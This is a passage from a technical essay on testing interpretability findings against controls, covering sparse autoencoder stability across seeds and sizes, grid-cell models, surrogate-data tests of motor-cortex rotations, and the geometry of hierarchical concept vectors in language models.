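where S′ is the slope of the penalty. For non-negative activity and the penalty |y|, the slope is 1, so y is wᵀx − λ when that is positive and zero otherwise. Changing w to lower the cost gives Δw ∝ (x − wy)y. The part with wy² affects only the length of w, which is fixed, so Δw ∝ xy remains. Since y is a function of wᵀx, this is the shared rule. ICA algorithms reach the same form from the other direction, with a linear neuron and a nonlinear learning rule.

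Brito and Gerstner tried ten functions f on whitened patches from the photographs that Olshausen and Field had used. Seven of them, including those from sparse coding and ICA, gave localised, oriented filters. With their signs flipped, the same seven functions gave random patterns. A linear f gave no selectivity. The remaining two were symmetric around zero and gave localised filters without an orientation.

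Their selectivity index predicts which functions work. It compares a random variable ℓ from a Laplace distribution (sharply peaked, with heavy tails) with a Gaussian random variable n, both with a variance of one.

SI = (⟨F(ℓ)⟩ − ⟨F(n)⟩) / σ

Here σ is a positive number that corrects for the scale of F. If the index is positive, the rule prefers outputs with heavy tails. For example, f(u) = u³ gives F(u) = u⁴/4. The average fourth power is 6 for the Laplace variable and 3 for the Gaussian one, so the averages of F are 6/4 = 1.5 and 3/4 = 0.75, and the index is positive. The same calculation works for other functions:

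| f(u) | F(u) | Laplace average | Gaussian average | Filters learned from whitened photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u³ | u⁴/4 | 1.5 | 0.75 | Localised and oriented |
| −u³ | −u⁴/4 | −1.5 | −0.75 | Random patterns |
| u | u²/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No selectivity |
| −1 if u > 0, +1 if u < 0 | −\|u\| | −0.71 | −0.80 | Localised and oriented (with a smoothed f) |

A linear rule (third row) fails because it maximises variance, which whitening has made equal in all directions. Maximising −|u| (last row) means minimising the average of |u| at a fixed variance, which favours sparseness.

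Brito and Gerstner found that localised, oriented filters had a higher ⟨F(wᵀx)⟩ than the other patterns they compared, for each of the five main functions. Many different rules lead to these filters because their outputs on photographs are heavy-tailed. The images therefore strongly constrain the result, and the exact form of f matters little if its index is positive.

For the same reason, we can't tell from the oriented cells in V1 which of these rules, if any, V1 follows. Brito and Gerstner add that the variety of field shapes is also a poor guide, because network size and preprocessing can affect it more than f does.

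They showed the effect of preprocessing by replacing exact whitening with the 1996 filter, which leaves some extra variance at coarse scales in these photographs. Networks with few neurons then learned fields that spread over most of the patch and resembled principal components. In a network of 1,000 neurons, competition between neurons brought back some smaller fields. An auditor who varied only f would have found the oriented filters very robust and missed their dependence on whitening.

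### Grid cells and the choice of target

Results on grid cells have been much less robust to design choices. A grid cell is a neuron that fires whenever an animal is at any of many places that form a hexagonal lattice. Several groups trained neural networks on path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements, and found units with grid-like activity. This suggested that grids arise from the task.

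Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, summarise their experiments from the previous year that tested this idea. The networks almost always learned to path-integrate but almost never developed grids, unless researchers had inserted them through mechanisms unrelated to path integration. One important choice is the target that a network must predict. The targets that led to grids were simulated place cells, each active around one location and inhibited in the area surrounding it, with active areas of nearly the same size.

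The PCA derivation, in which the principal components are waves if covariance depends only on distance, helps explain why the target matters. Without the inhibitory surround, the longest waves have the most variance. Adding the surround moves the peak in variance to a particular wavelength, which is the same in every direction. Three waves of that length at 60 degrees to each other add up to a hexagonal lattice.

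Another common constraint is that firing rates cannot be negative, so a pattern of waves needs a constant added to raise its lowest point to zero. That constant is 1.41 times the pattern's standard deviation for a single wave, 2 times for two perpendicular waves of equal strength, and only 1.22 times for the hexagonal lattice. This rough comparison suggests how requiring non-negative firing rates could favour hexagons whether or not the network path-integrates.

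Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, defend the trained networks. They use the theory of pattern formation to explain when and why hexagonal grids appear, and identify non-negative firing and centre-surround structure as the important conditions. They also report that the trained networks fit neural responses significantly better than hand-designed models. On this view, a theory of grid cells should predict that the grids depend on the network's design. Schaeffer and colleagues regard that dependence as evidence that path integration does not produce the grids.

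Removing path integration from the objective helps to separate these claims. According to the review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), objectives that reward only an efficient code for position already produce hexagonal cells, but their lattices point in different directions. Adding path integration aligns them. Shared orientation is therefore better evidence for path integration than the hexagons alone, which are weak evidence.

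### SAEs from different seeds

For an SAE, the easiest thing to change is the random seed. The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so a researcher has to match the latents of two SAEs before comparing them. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They called a latent shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions paired it with the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

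Besides the SAEs on Llama 3 8B, they trained nine SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. The first two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. Across all nine, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

This second figure is surprisingly high. If every latent had the same 58% chance of being unmatched in each comparison, only about 1.3% (0.58⁸) would be unmatched in all eight. So some latents must be much more reproducible than others.

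The settings also affected the overlap. It was lower with larger dictionaries and with more active latents, and it rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had more overlap than Top-k SAEs. An overlap of 42% therefore depends on the SAE's design as well as on the language model, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the model's features are real.

Nelson and colleagues proved that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable activities. They also measured the stability of both in Top-k SAEs on Pythia-160M, with 40 latents active at a time. Matched decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but the sets of active latents had an intersection-over-union of only 0.40, or about 23 shared latents out of 40. When they allowed negative activities, the overlap rose to about 31 out of 40. An auditor making a claim about where a latent is active should therefore compare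 activities as well as directions.

### When single latents change but their subspace recurs

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 Top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and changed only the random starting weights. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own, which means an angle of about 45 degrees or less. Random directions would almost never be that close.

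On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Around half of the latents were stable and a tenth were unstable. With more training, the unstable share fell at first but then stayed at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their automatic explanations tended to describe spelling or punctuation. To compare the importance of the two groups fairly, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did more damage to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions.

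An unstable latent may still be part of a reproducible structure. Suppose a network represents hue as a point on a circle, in a plane within its activation space. One SAE could cover the plane with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both can reconstruct any hue from at most two active latents, and their average sparsity penalty is the same if all hues are equally common. But each latent is 60 degrees from the nearest latents in the other SAE, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match. Both sets of latents span the same plane, but the seed determines how they divide it.

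Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect in data with planted features, 80 in general directions in 32 dimensions and another 20 confined to a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every SAE, while those in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25.

In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also described the unstable latents of other SAEs well. But these latents had an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions they use) of 59% to 65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. That is more than 450 dimensions, a much looser description than a plane. The result makes it plausible that SAEs divide shared regions differently, but as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prove that this causes every unstable latent.

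### Dictionaries of different sizes

Changing the size of the dictionary can change which concepts have a latent. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, which they call stitching, and measured the effect on reconstruction.

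Adding a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one usually reduced the error if its cosine similarity with every latent there was below 0.7. These novel latents carry information that the smaller SAE missed. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. Adding a latent with a closer counterpart tended to increase the error, because the SAE then represented the same information twice, but such a latent could replace its counterpart instead.

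Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with a single latent. The sparseness penalty favours the second solution, as it favoured the merged latent for "dog".

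To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. A language model given explanations of the parts picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But a meta-SAE is itself trained for sparseness, so it would return a sparse breakdown of almost any set of directions. Its breakdowns also explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. The parts had close matches among the latents of smaller SAEs trained directly on activations, which makes them more credible, although those SAEs were also trained for sparseness.

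Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found much more agreement between sizes. They assume that a language model builds its representations from a fixed set of atomic features. They prove that, under further conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of these features, beginning with the most common. Many latents in a small SAE should then reappear in every larger one.

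They tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For PCA the overlap was mostly 0% and never above 15%, so not every analysis of these models would produce as much overlap as the SAEs did.

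Common features may explain part of the contrast with the low overlap between seeds. A small dictionary has room mainly for common features, and Gerasimov and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, found that frequently active latents tend to be more reproducible. The models also differed, and a vector that summarises a whole text may have a simpler structure than activations at a single token.

The results for hierarchies are harder to reconcile with earlier work. Dorrell's derivation rules out a latent that is active only when another one is, but Peng and colleagues predict that large SAEs contain both parent and child features. The two derivations use different objectives. Dorrell penalises total activity, which falls when a parent and child merge, while Peng and colleagues limit the number of active latents and assume that the limit suits the data. In their experiments, some parent features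 disappeared as the dictionary grew, then returned at larger sizes. An auditor who tested only two or three sizes could have concluded that the loss was permanent.

### Encoders that share an assumption

Two SAE designs can agree because their encoders share a limitation. Hindupur and colleagues showed this with clusters of points in two dimensions. A straight line could separate each cluster far from the origin from the rest, but no straight line could do this for the clusters near the origin. An ordinary SAE and a JumpReLU SAE each had a latent that identified a distant cluster perfectly (an F1 of 1), but neither had a latent with an F1 above 0.5 for a cluster near the origin. In both designs, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so if both failed to find a cluster near the origin, that would be very weak evidence that none exists.

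The researchers then built SpaDE, an encoder with different assumptions, which measures how far an input is from a set of learned points. It identified both kinds of cluster perfectly. SpaDE is also biased, because its design is based on the assumption that distance separates concepts, and it sometimes divided one cluster into several.

Top-k SAEs have a different weakness. Hindupur and colleagues made five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. A Top-k SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only if k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. Ordinary and JumpReLU SAEs did better, since they can use more latents for some inputs than for others. An auditor testing a claim about a concept that may occupy many dimensions would therefore learn more from comparing a Top-k SAE with a JumpReLU SAE than from comparing two Top-k SAEs.

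Switching from an ordinary SAE to a Top-k or JumpReLU design leaves some assumptions unchanged. One is that the latents at one token are independent of those at every other token. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priors in Time* that standard SAEs make this assumption by summing a loss computed separately for each token. But in the language models they studied, the preceding 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance of an activation vector.

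To vary the objective, Lubana and colleagues built a method that first predicts each activation vector from the preceding ones and then applies a sparse code to the remainder. They report that it traces the boundaries between events in a story, which standard SAEs do poorly. A claim that a model lacks slowly changing features should therefore be tested with a method of this kind, even if many standard SAEs support it.

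### Stable artifacts and unstable features

Keeping only the latents that recur across seeds can fail to remove artifacts of the objective, because the objective may produce the same artifact every time. PCA is an extreme case. It returns the same answer on every run, including any phantom oscillations, except for the signs of its components and ties between eigenvalues. Likewise, if merging "animal" and "dog" lowers an SAE's loss, many different seeds may produce the same merged latent.

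Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison of SAE designs on GPT-2 shows how much stability depends on the objective:

| SAE design | Average number of active latents | Share of variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Top-k | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

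The ordinary SAE is by far the most stable design, but it explains the least variance, and its L1 penalty is the one that rewards merged latents in the dog example. An auditor who chose a design by stability alone could therefore get a bias that recurs reliably across seeds. Agreement between seeds mainly rules out results that depend on the starting point, so she has to change the penalty to test for bias from it.

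A real feature can also fail to recur. In the hue example, the network represents hue, but no single latent reappears. A shortage of latents can have the same effect. Suppose a network has 100 rare features that are equally useful for reconstruction, and the SAE has room for only 40. If each run learns a random 40, two runs share only 16 on average. Each feature appears in 40% of runs, so none would count as stable, even though all 100 are real.

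Paulo and Belrose found unmatched latents that would fit this description. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it was active, although its counterpart in the other SAE was almost entirely unlike it. Discarding the latent because it appeared in only one run would be premature, though a good score does not prove that the language model uses such a feature. An auditor can look for the same feature in several more SAEs or train a probe for it directly.

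## Test patterns in recorded activity against surrogates that keep the simple statistics

Neuroscientists can alter a recording after the experiment, although they can't retrain a monkey's brain on noise. The altered recordings, called surrogates, let them test whether a pattern across many neurons follows from simpler properties of the data, such as smooth changes in firing rates, correlations between neurons, and similar responses to similar movements. These properties alone can create striking patterns, including the phantom oscillations that PCA produces from smooth data.

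### Why ordinary shuffles are too weak

Suppose the activity of a population of neurons follows a smooth loop. If a researcher creates surrogates by shuffling the time points separately for each neuron, the shuffling destroys the loop, and the real recording looks more like a smooth loop than any surrogate does. The p-value is tiny, but it shows only that firing rates change gradually, so nearly any recording would pass the test.

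*Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* explains why other simple shuffles have similar problems. A representation can look stable over time for two uninteresting reasons. If the neurons are so strongly correlated that their activity varies along a single dimension, the representation can't change at all, and if firing rates change slowly, it can't change much within a trial. Each shuffle controls for only one of these reasons, because shuffling time points keeps the dimensionality but destroys the smoothness, while shuffling task conditions does the reverse.

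An earlier control kept the smoothness by matching frequencies. *The Largest Response Component in the Motor Cortex Reflects Movement Timing* concerns a component of activity that is the same whichever movement the monkey makes. The researchers replaced each neuron's responses with random ones of the same frequency content, 1,000 times for each of six data sets. In these surrogates, the analysis never found a component with more than 18% of its variance common to all conditions, while the real recordings had components with up to 98%, a gap too large for smoothness to explain. But the surrogates were essentially filtered noise and didn't look like real responses, so the researchers added further controls.

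Work on language models still uses simple shuffles. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) includes a random reordering of the layers among its controls for the path that activations take through a network. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers tend to have similar activations, and almost any reordering makes the path longer and more jagged. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) shuffles the order of tokens before measuring the number of dimensions again. This shuffle can't affect a measure that ignores order, and if a measure does depend on order, smoothness alone may be enough to make the original and shuffled results differ.

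### Random data with the same means and covariances

Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) proposed a stricter test in *Structure in neural population recordings*. The researcher first arranges the recording in a three-dimensional array Z, where Z(t, n, k) is the firing rate of neuron n at time t in condition k. One well-known data set has 61 time points, 218 neurons and 108 conditions, or about 1.4 million numbers.

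She then subtracts the average for each time, each neuron and each condition, and computes a covariance matrix along each side of the block. For two times s and t, the entry is

C(s, t) = Σₙ Σₖ Z(s, n, k) Z(t, n, k)

The matrices for neurons and conditions have the same form. The time matrix captures smoothness, the neuron matrix captures which neurons vary together, and the condition matrix captures which conditions evoke similar activity. For the data set above, the three matrices contain about 32,000 separate numbers. A covariance for every pair of entries in the block would require about a trillion, far more than one recording could determine.

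The next step is to generate surrogates that match these statistics and are otherwise as random as possible. Elsayed and Cunningham offer two methods. Tensor maximum entropy finds the probability distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the least additional structure, among all those that have the right means and covariances. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* sets out the equations. The solution is a Gaussian distribution with a simple form. Any block is a weighted sum of products of one time pattern, one neuron pattern and one condition pattern, where the patterns are the eigenvectors of the three covariance matrices. The method draws each weight independently, with variance

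1 / (αᵢ + βⱼ + γₗ)

for time pattern i, neuron pattern j and condition pattern l. It chooses the numbers α, β and γ so that all three covariance matrices come out right on average. A single surrogate can deviate from them.

The second method, corrected Fisher randomization, shuffles the recorded data itself, then applies a weight matrix to bring the covariances as close as possible to their original values. Li (2018) notes in a commentary on the work, *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits*, that this method takes less computation but may carry extra information from the recording into the surrogates.

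Finally, the researcher repeats the entire analysis on every surrogate and computes a p-value. She can also match fewer covariances to find out which ones a pattern depends on. If the pattern is absent from surrogates that match only the time covariance but appears in surrogates that also match the neuron covariance, correlations between neurons are part of the explanation.

### Rotations in motor cortex

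Elsayed and Cunningham applied their test to two published findings, one from prefrontal cortex and one from motor cortex. In the motor cortex study, *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, Churchland and colleagues (2012) reported that population activity rotates while a monkey reaches for a target. They took this as evidence that motor cortex works as a dynamical system, in which the current state of the population drives the next one, rather than a set of neurons that each encode some property of the movement.

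Their method, jPCA, has three steps, which *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex* describes. It subtracts each neuron's average response over all conditions, reduces the data to six principal components, and fits the equation

dX/dt = MX, with Mᵀ = −M

Here X is the vector of six components and M is the same matrix for all conditions. The restriction on M makes XᵀMX zero, so the velocity is always perpendicular to X and the activity can only rotate about the origin. In two dimensions, it moves in a circle at constant speed.

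Surrogates can rotate too. Suppose two neurons trace one full circle per trial, one following a cosine and the other a sine, and eight conditions start at evenly spaced points on the circle. The time covariance records that both curves are equally common, and the neuron covariance records that both neurons vary equally. Neither records which neuron follows which curve. In a surrogate, each condition therefore has the form

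x₁ = a cos t + b sin t and x₂ = c cos t + d sin t

with random a, b, c and d. The path is an ellipse, and its direction depends on the sign of ad − bc. If the surrogates don't match the condition covariance, all eight conditions rotate in the same direction in only one surrogate out of 128. If they do match it, the share rises to 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%, because the conditions can then differ in fewer ways.

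The rotations in the monkey data were stronger than those in Elsayed and Cunningham's surrogates. But Li points out that the surrogates also contained some rotation, and that a dynamical model resembled the surrogates that kept all three covariances as much as it resembled the recording. If one group of neurons excites another and suppresses itself, the two groups' activity will be correlated, so the covariance reflects part of the dynamics. A pattern that is no stronger in the recording than in the surrogates may therefore still result from real dynamics.

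### A sequence instead of a dynamical system

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues reanalysed Churchland's data in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* (2019) and offered a simpler description. They sorted the 218 neurons by when each reached its peak, and found a wave of activity passing through the population in roughly the same order in every condition. A consistent delay between neurons is enough to produce a curved path when their firing rates are plotted against each other.

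They then simulated neurons with bell-shaped responses, each peaking slightly later than the one before. The height of each response was random and unrelated to movement. At first jPCA returned noise, but when half of the conditions started 150 milliseconds later than the others, it returned circles. It returned no circles when all neurons peaked together, even with different starting times.

These results are explained by the first step of jPCA, which subtracts the average across conditions. If the timing is the same in every condition, only random differences in height remain, and these are unrelated from neuron to neuron. If some conditions are early and the others late, half the difference between the early and late waves remains, with opposite signs in the two groups. This difference also travels through the population, so jPCA finds a rotation.

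Lebedev and colleagues consider the subtraction arbitrary, and without it jPCA found circles in all their datasets that contained a sequence. *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex* defends the subtraction by arguing that the first two components would otherwise be nearly the same in all conditions. The simulations partly support this argument, since the subtraction removed a sequence with fixed timing. Churchland's rotations therefore require differences between conditions. These could be differences in timing, but the simulations can't show that this was the case in the monkey.

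Elsayed and Cunningham's test can't settle this dispute. Their surrogates don't preserve the order in which neurons peak, because that order links particular neurons to particular times. A recording that contains only a sequence with variable timing could therefore show stronger rotations than the surrogates. The test rules out the three covariances as a full explanation of the rotations, but Lebedev and colleagues propose a different explanation.

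They also argue that jPCA would find rotations in data combined from several monkeys, whose neurons can't drive one another. To show how flexible linear transformations are, they used regression to turn the recorded activity into a circle and into a figure of eight. Both shapes appeared even for conditions left out of the fit, so finding a shape this way isn't enough to conclude that motor cortex computes it.

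Other evidence for a dynamical system doesn't depend on jPCA. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* compares how simply one can describe the block of data along its neuron side and along its condition side. In idealised linear models, the description is simpler along the neuron side if the responses reflect external variables, and along the condition side if they reflect population dynamics. The description was simpler along the neuron side for every data set from primary visual cortex, and along the condition side for every data set from motor cortex. Among existing models of motor cortex, only the dynamical ones agreed with the recordings.

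Even if rotations reflect a dynamical system, that system need not lie within motor cortex. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports rotations in artificial networks that control a model arm using feedback from the limb, including networks without recurrent connections, so the feedback loop through the body can supply the dynamics. By contrast, *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* found strong rotations in a recurrent network trained on a decision task and, like Lebedev and colleagues, interprets them as a by-product of sequential activity.

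Humphries's *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* distinguishes the weak principle, that reducing activity to a few dimensions is a convenient way to describe it, from the strong principle, that those dimensions show how the circuit actually computes. Rotations can be a fair summary of the recordings under the weak principle while the strong claim remains open. Humphries also warns that the size of the time steps affects the apparent number of dimensions, because shorter steps usually lower the correlations between neurons. A researcher should therefore use the same time steps for the recording and the surrogates.

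A test against surrogates may also fail to reach significance simply because too few signals were recorded. The feedback study found that rotations in neural activity were significant against surrogates from tensor maximum entropy, but not after the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match the number of muscle and movement signals.

### Surrogates for language-model activations

An auditor can apply the same test to a language model by replacing times with token positions, neurons with dimensions of the activation vector, and conditions with texts. For many claims, a simpler surrogate is enough, as long as it removes the claimed structure and keeps the rest.

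| Surrogate activations | What they keep | Claims they can test |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance | Average, variances and pairwise correlations | Clusters, sparse directions and curved shapes |
| One random vector for each token type | Which token occurs where | Whether a result needs more than token identity |
| Activations exchanged among occurrences of the same token | Token identity and the spread for each token | Whether a result depends on context |
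| Activations exchanged among tokens at the same position | Typical activations at each position | Whether a result needs more than position |
| All activations rotated together | All distances and angles | Claims about individual neurons |
| Activations rotated separately in each condition | Distances within each condition | Whether conditions share directions |

Matched Gaussian surrogates cannot test principal components, because these depend only on the covariance matrix, which the surrogates preserve. The surrogates also break the link between activations and text. An SAE trained on them could not have a latent for Arabic script, so the loss of readable latents would be little evidence about the original dictionary. A surrogate for testing claims about readability has to preserve token identity.

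*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) uses one random vector per token as a baseline. The researchers train a probe on these vectors as they do on the real ones and subtract its performance, which removes what a probe can achieve by learning the distribution of labels. They draw every entry between 0 and 1, so two random vectors have an expected cosine of about 0.75 (1/4 divided by 1/3). That may not matter for a flexible probe, but it would make the vectors a poor baseline for a claim about angles.

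Rotating each condition's activations separately tests for directions shared between conditions. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) measures, among other things, whether a classifier trained to read a property in some conditions also works in others. Its null model reorders the activation dimensions separately in each of eight conditions. Reordering is a special kind of rotation, so it keeps the geometry within each condition but destroys directions shared between them. A score above this null is evidence of shared directions, although words that recur across the prompts could also produce those directions.

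Activations from language models often lie in a narrow cone because they share a large component. *Context Is King* (2026) keeps this cone in its surrogates. The study gives a model a scrambled order for familiar items, such as the days of the week, and measures how well the distances between activations match the new order. For sets of twelve items, none of 2,000 surrogates matched it as well as the real activations did. For sets of seven, p was at most 0.008. Small sets limit how low p can go, because a circle of seven items is the same from any of seven starting points and in either direction. At least 14 of the 5,040 possible orders therefore tie, so a test that compared all orders could not give a p below 0.0028.

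### Nearly perpendicular concepts

Researchers sometimes report that a language model represents different concepts in nearly perpendicular directions. To judge such a claim, an auditor needs to know how close to perpendicular random directions are. Take two random unit vectors in n dimensions, and choose the axes so that the first vector lies along one of them. The cosine between the vectors is then a single coordinate of the second vector. The squares of its n coordinates add up to one, so each square is 1/n on average, and the cosine has a standard deviation of

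1/√n

The cosine between two random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B, has a standard deviation of about 0.021, so a typical pair is within about 1.2 degrees of a right angle. A cosine of 0.02 between the directions for "sadness" and "joy" would therefore not be evidence that training had made them perpendicular. A value of 0.2 would need an explanation, because it is almost ten standard deviations from zero.

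Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, made a more specific claim about the older Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions. To predict the next token, a language model compares its final activation vector with an unembedding vector for each possible token. Park and colleagues whitened the unembedding vectors and estimated a vector for each of 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They reasoned that making an animal word more likely shouldn't change the odds of a mammal relative to a bird, so the vector for a parent concept, such as "animal", should be perpendicular to the difference between child and parent, such as "mammal" minus "animal". The cosines they measured were close to zero, as predicted.

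A LessWrong post, *The geometry of feelings and nonsense in large language models*, then applied Park and colleagues' code to other lists of words. Joy appeared perpendicular to sadness, but perpendicular directions also appeared for made-up categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". The made-up categories also formed the corners of a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions), as Park and colleagues had reported for natural categories.

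Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues developed the criticism in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They obtained the same plots from a random, untrained unembedding matrix, and traced the results to whitening and the number of dimensions. If a vocabulary had no more tokens than the space has dimensions, whitening could make all token vectors exactly perpendicular, and the predicted relations would hold for any invented hierarchy. Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, too many for whitening to make all their vectors exactly perpendicular, but Golechha and colleagues argue that most will still be close.

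### Nested lists of words

The number of dimensions alone doesn't explain why a parent concept's vector p is nearly perpendicular to c − p, where c is the child's vector. If p and c are unrelated perpendicular vectors of the same length, then p·(c − p) = −p·p, and the cosine between p and c − p is −1/√2, or about −0.71. A cosine near zero requires the child's vector to contain the parent's. Consistent with this, Park and colleagues found cosines far from zero when they replaced each parent with a random concept.

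However, nested word lists produce this perpendicular relation even when the word vectors carry no meaning. Suppose each concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors, and the words have random perpendicular vectors of squared length s. If the parent concept has N words and vector p, then p·p is s/N. The child's words are a subset of the parent's, so for the child's vector c, p·c is also s/N, and p·(c − p) is zero. (Golechha and colleagues' example adds the vectors instead of averaging them, which breaks this relation.) Park and colleagues give the same explanation in an appendix to a later version of their paper.

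That version added a good matched surrogate, in which Park and colleagues shuffled which token had which unembedding vector. This keeps the set of vectors, and therefore their mean and covariance, but removes the link to meaning. With complete word lists, the shuffled vectors were as perpendicular as the real ones. Park and colleagues then estimated each concept from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the child's sample no longer lay inside the parent's. The real cosines stayed near zero, while the shuffled ones fell to around −0.2.

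They regard −0.2 as far from chance in so many dimensions and conclude that the real vectors reflect the semantic hierarchy. But the shuffled value follows from the sampling. With 70% of the words, p·p rises to s/(0.7N) because the average is noisier, while p·c remains s/N on average:

| How one makes the vectors, without any meaning | Expected cosine between p and c − p |
|---|---|
| Unrelated vectors of equal length | −0.71 |
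| Averages of nested word lists | 0 |
| Averages of separate 70% samples, child with half of the parent's words | −0.24 |
| Averages of separate 70% samples, child with a quarter of the parent's words | −0.16 |

The noise matters less if the words of a category share a strong common direction. The difference between real and shuffled vectors is therefore evidence that WordNet categories have such directions, which is a weaker claim than orthogonality. Words that Park and colleagues had kept out of the estimation also support the weaker claim, because they projected onto their concept's vector about as strongly as predicted, but not after shuffling.

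Evidence for orthogonality itself has to come from individual concepts. If a concept's children together cover all its words, the average of p·(c − p) over the children, weighted by their size, is zero for any vectors. Individual children can still lie above or below zero, so it is informative that individual cosines in Gemma stayed close to zero. Without whitening, however, the cosines were not close to zero.

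Park and colleagues also added concept vectors to the model's final activations. Adding the difference between the "animal" and "plant" vectors changed the relative log-probability of animal and plant words by 5.1 on average, and that of reptile and mammal words by only −0.06. Each change equals the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two unembedding vectors, whatever the text, so the experiment measures the same geometry again and is not an independent causal test.

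In a reply about joy and sadness under the LessWrong post, one of the paper's authors said that the plot used no estimated vector for joy and so contained no information about its direction. The critics also reported the authors' argument that the two concepts need not point in opposite directions, because some contexts should make both words more likely. The critics were still concerned about what this means for steering a model along such directions.

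More recent studies include shuffled controls from the start. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) fits linear maps that predict a concept's parent. In four models, accuracy was between 0.74 and 0.84, and fell below 0.02 when the researchers assigned wrong parents. But they shuffled only the test labels and reused maps fitted to the correct labels. The control shows that the maps predict the right parents, but it can't show whether fitting maps to wrong labels would produce the same structure.

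*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses two shuffles on trees of 15 related concepts. The first reassigns vectors across the whole vocabulary, and the second permutes the 15 vectors within each tree. Real vectors could do better than those from the first shuffle just because animal words resemble one another more than they resemble words for tools. Only the second shuffle tests whether the arrangement within the tree matches the hierarchy. The paper also compares Gemma's unembedding vectors with those of word2vec, a much simpler method that learns from which words occur near each other, and attributes the hierarchical geometry to word co-occurrence in the text.

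## Randomise the network, or freeze part of the dictionary

Surrogate activations don't change the network itself. With an artificial network, an auditor can also remove what was learned by keeping the architecture, replacing the trained weights with random ones, and repeating the whole analysis. If a pattern is just as strong in the random network, it isn't evidence of anything the network learned. Generating random weights takes almost no compute, although repeating the analysis may take a lot.

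Neuroscience has no control as clean as randomising a network. A newborn macaque is perhaps the nearest equivalent, since it has seen nothing, but development before birth has already organised its visual cortex. The related control of freezing part of the dictionary at random values does have a precedent in Olshausen and Field's test with random basis functions.

### Saliency maps on random weights

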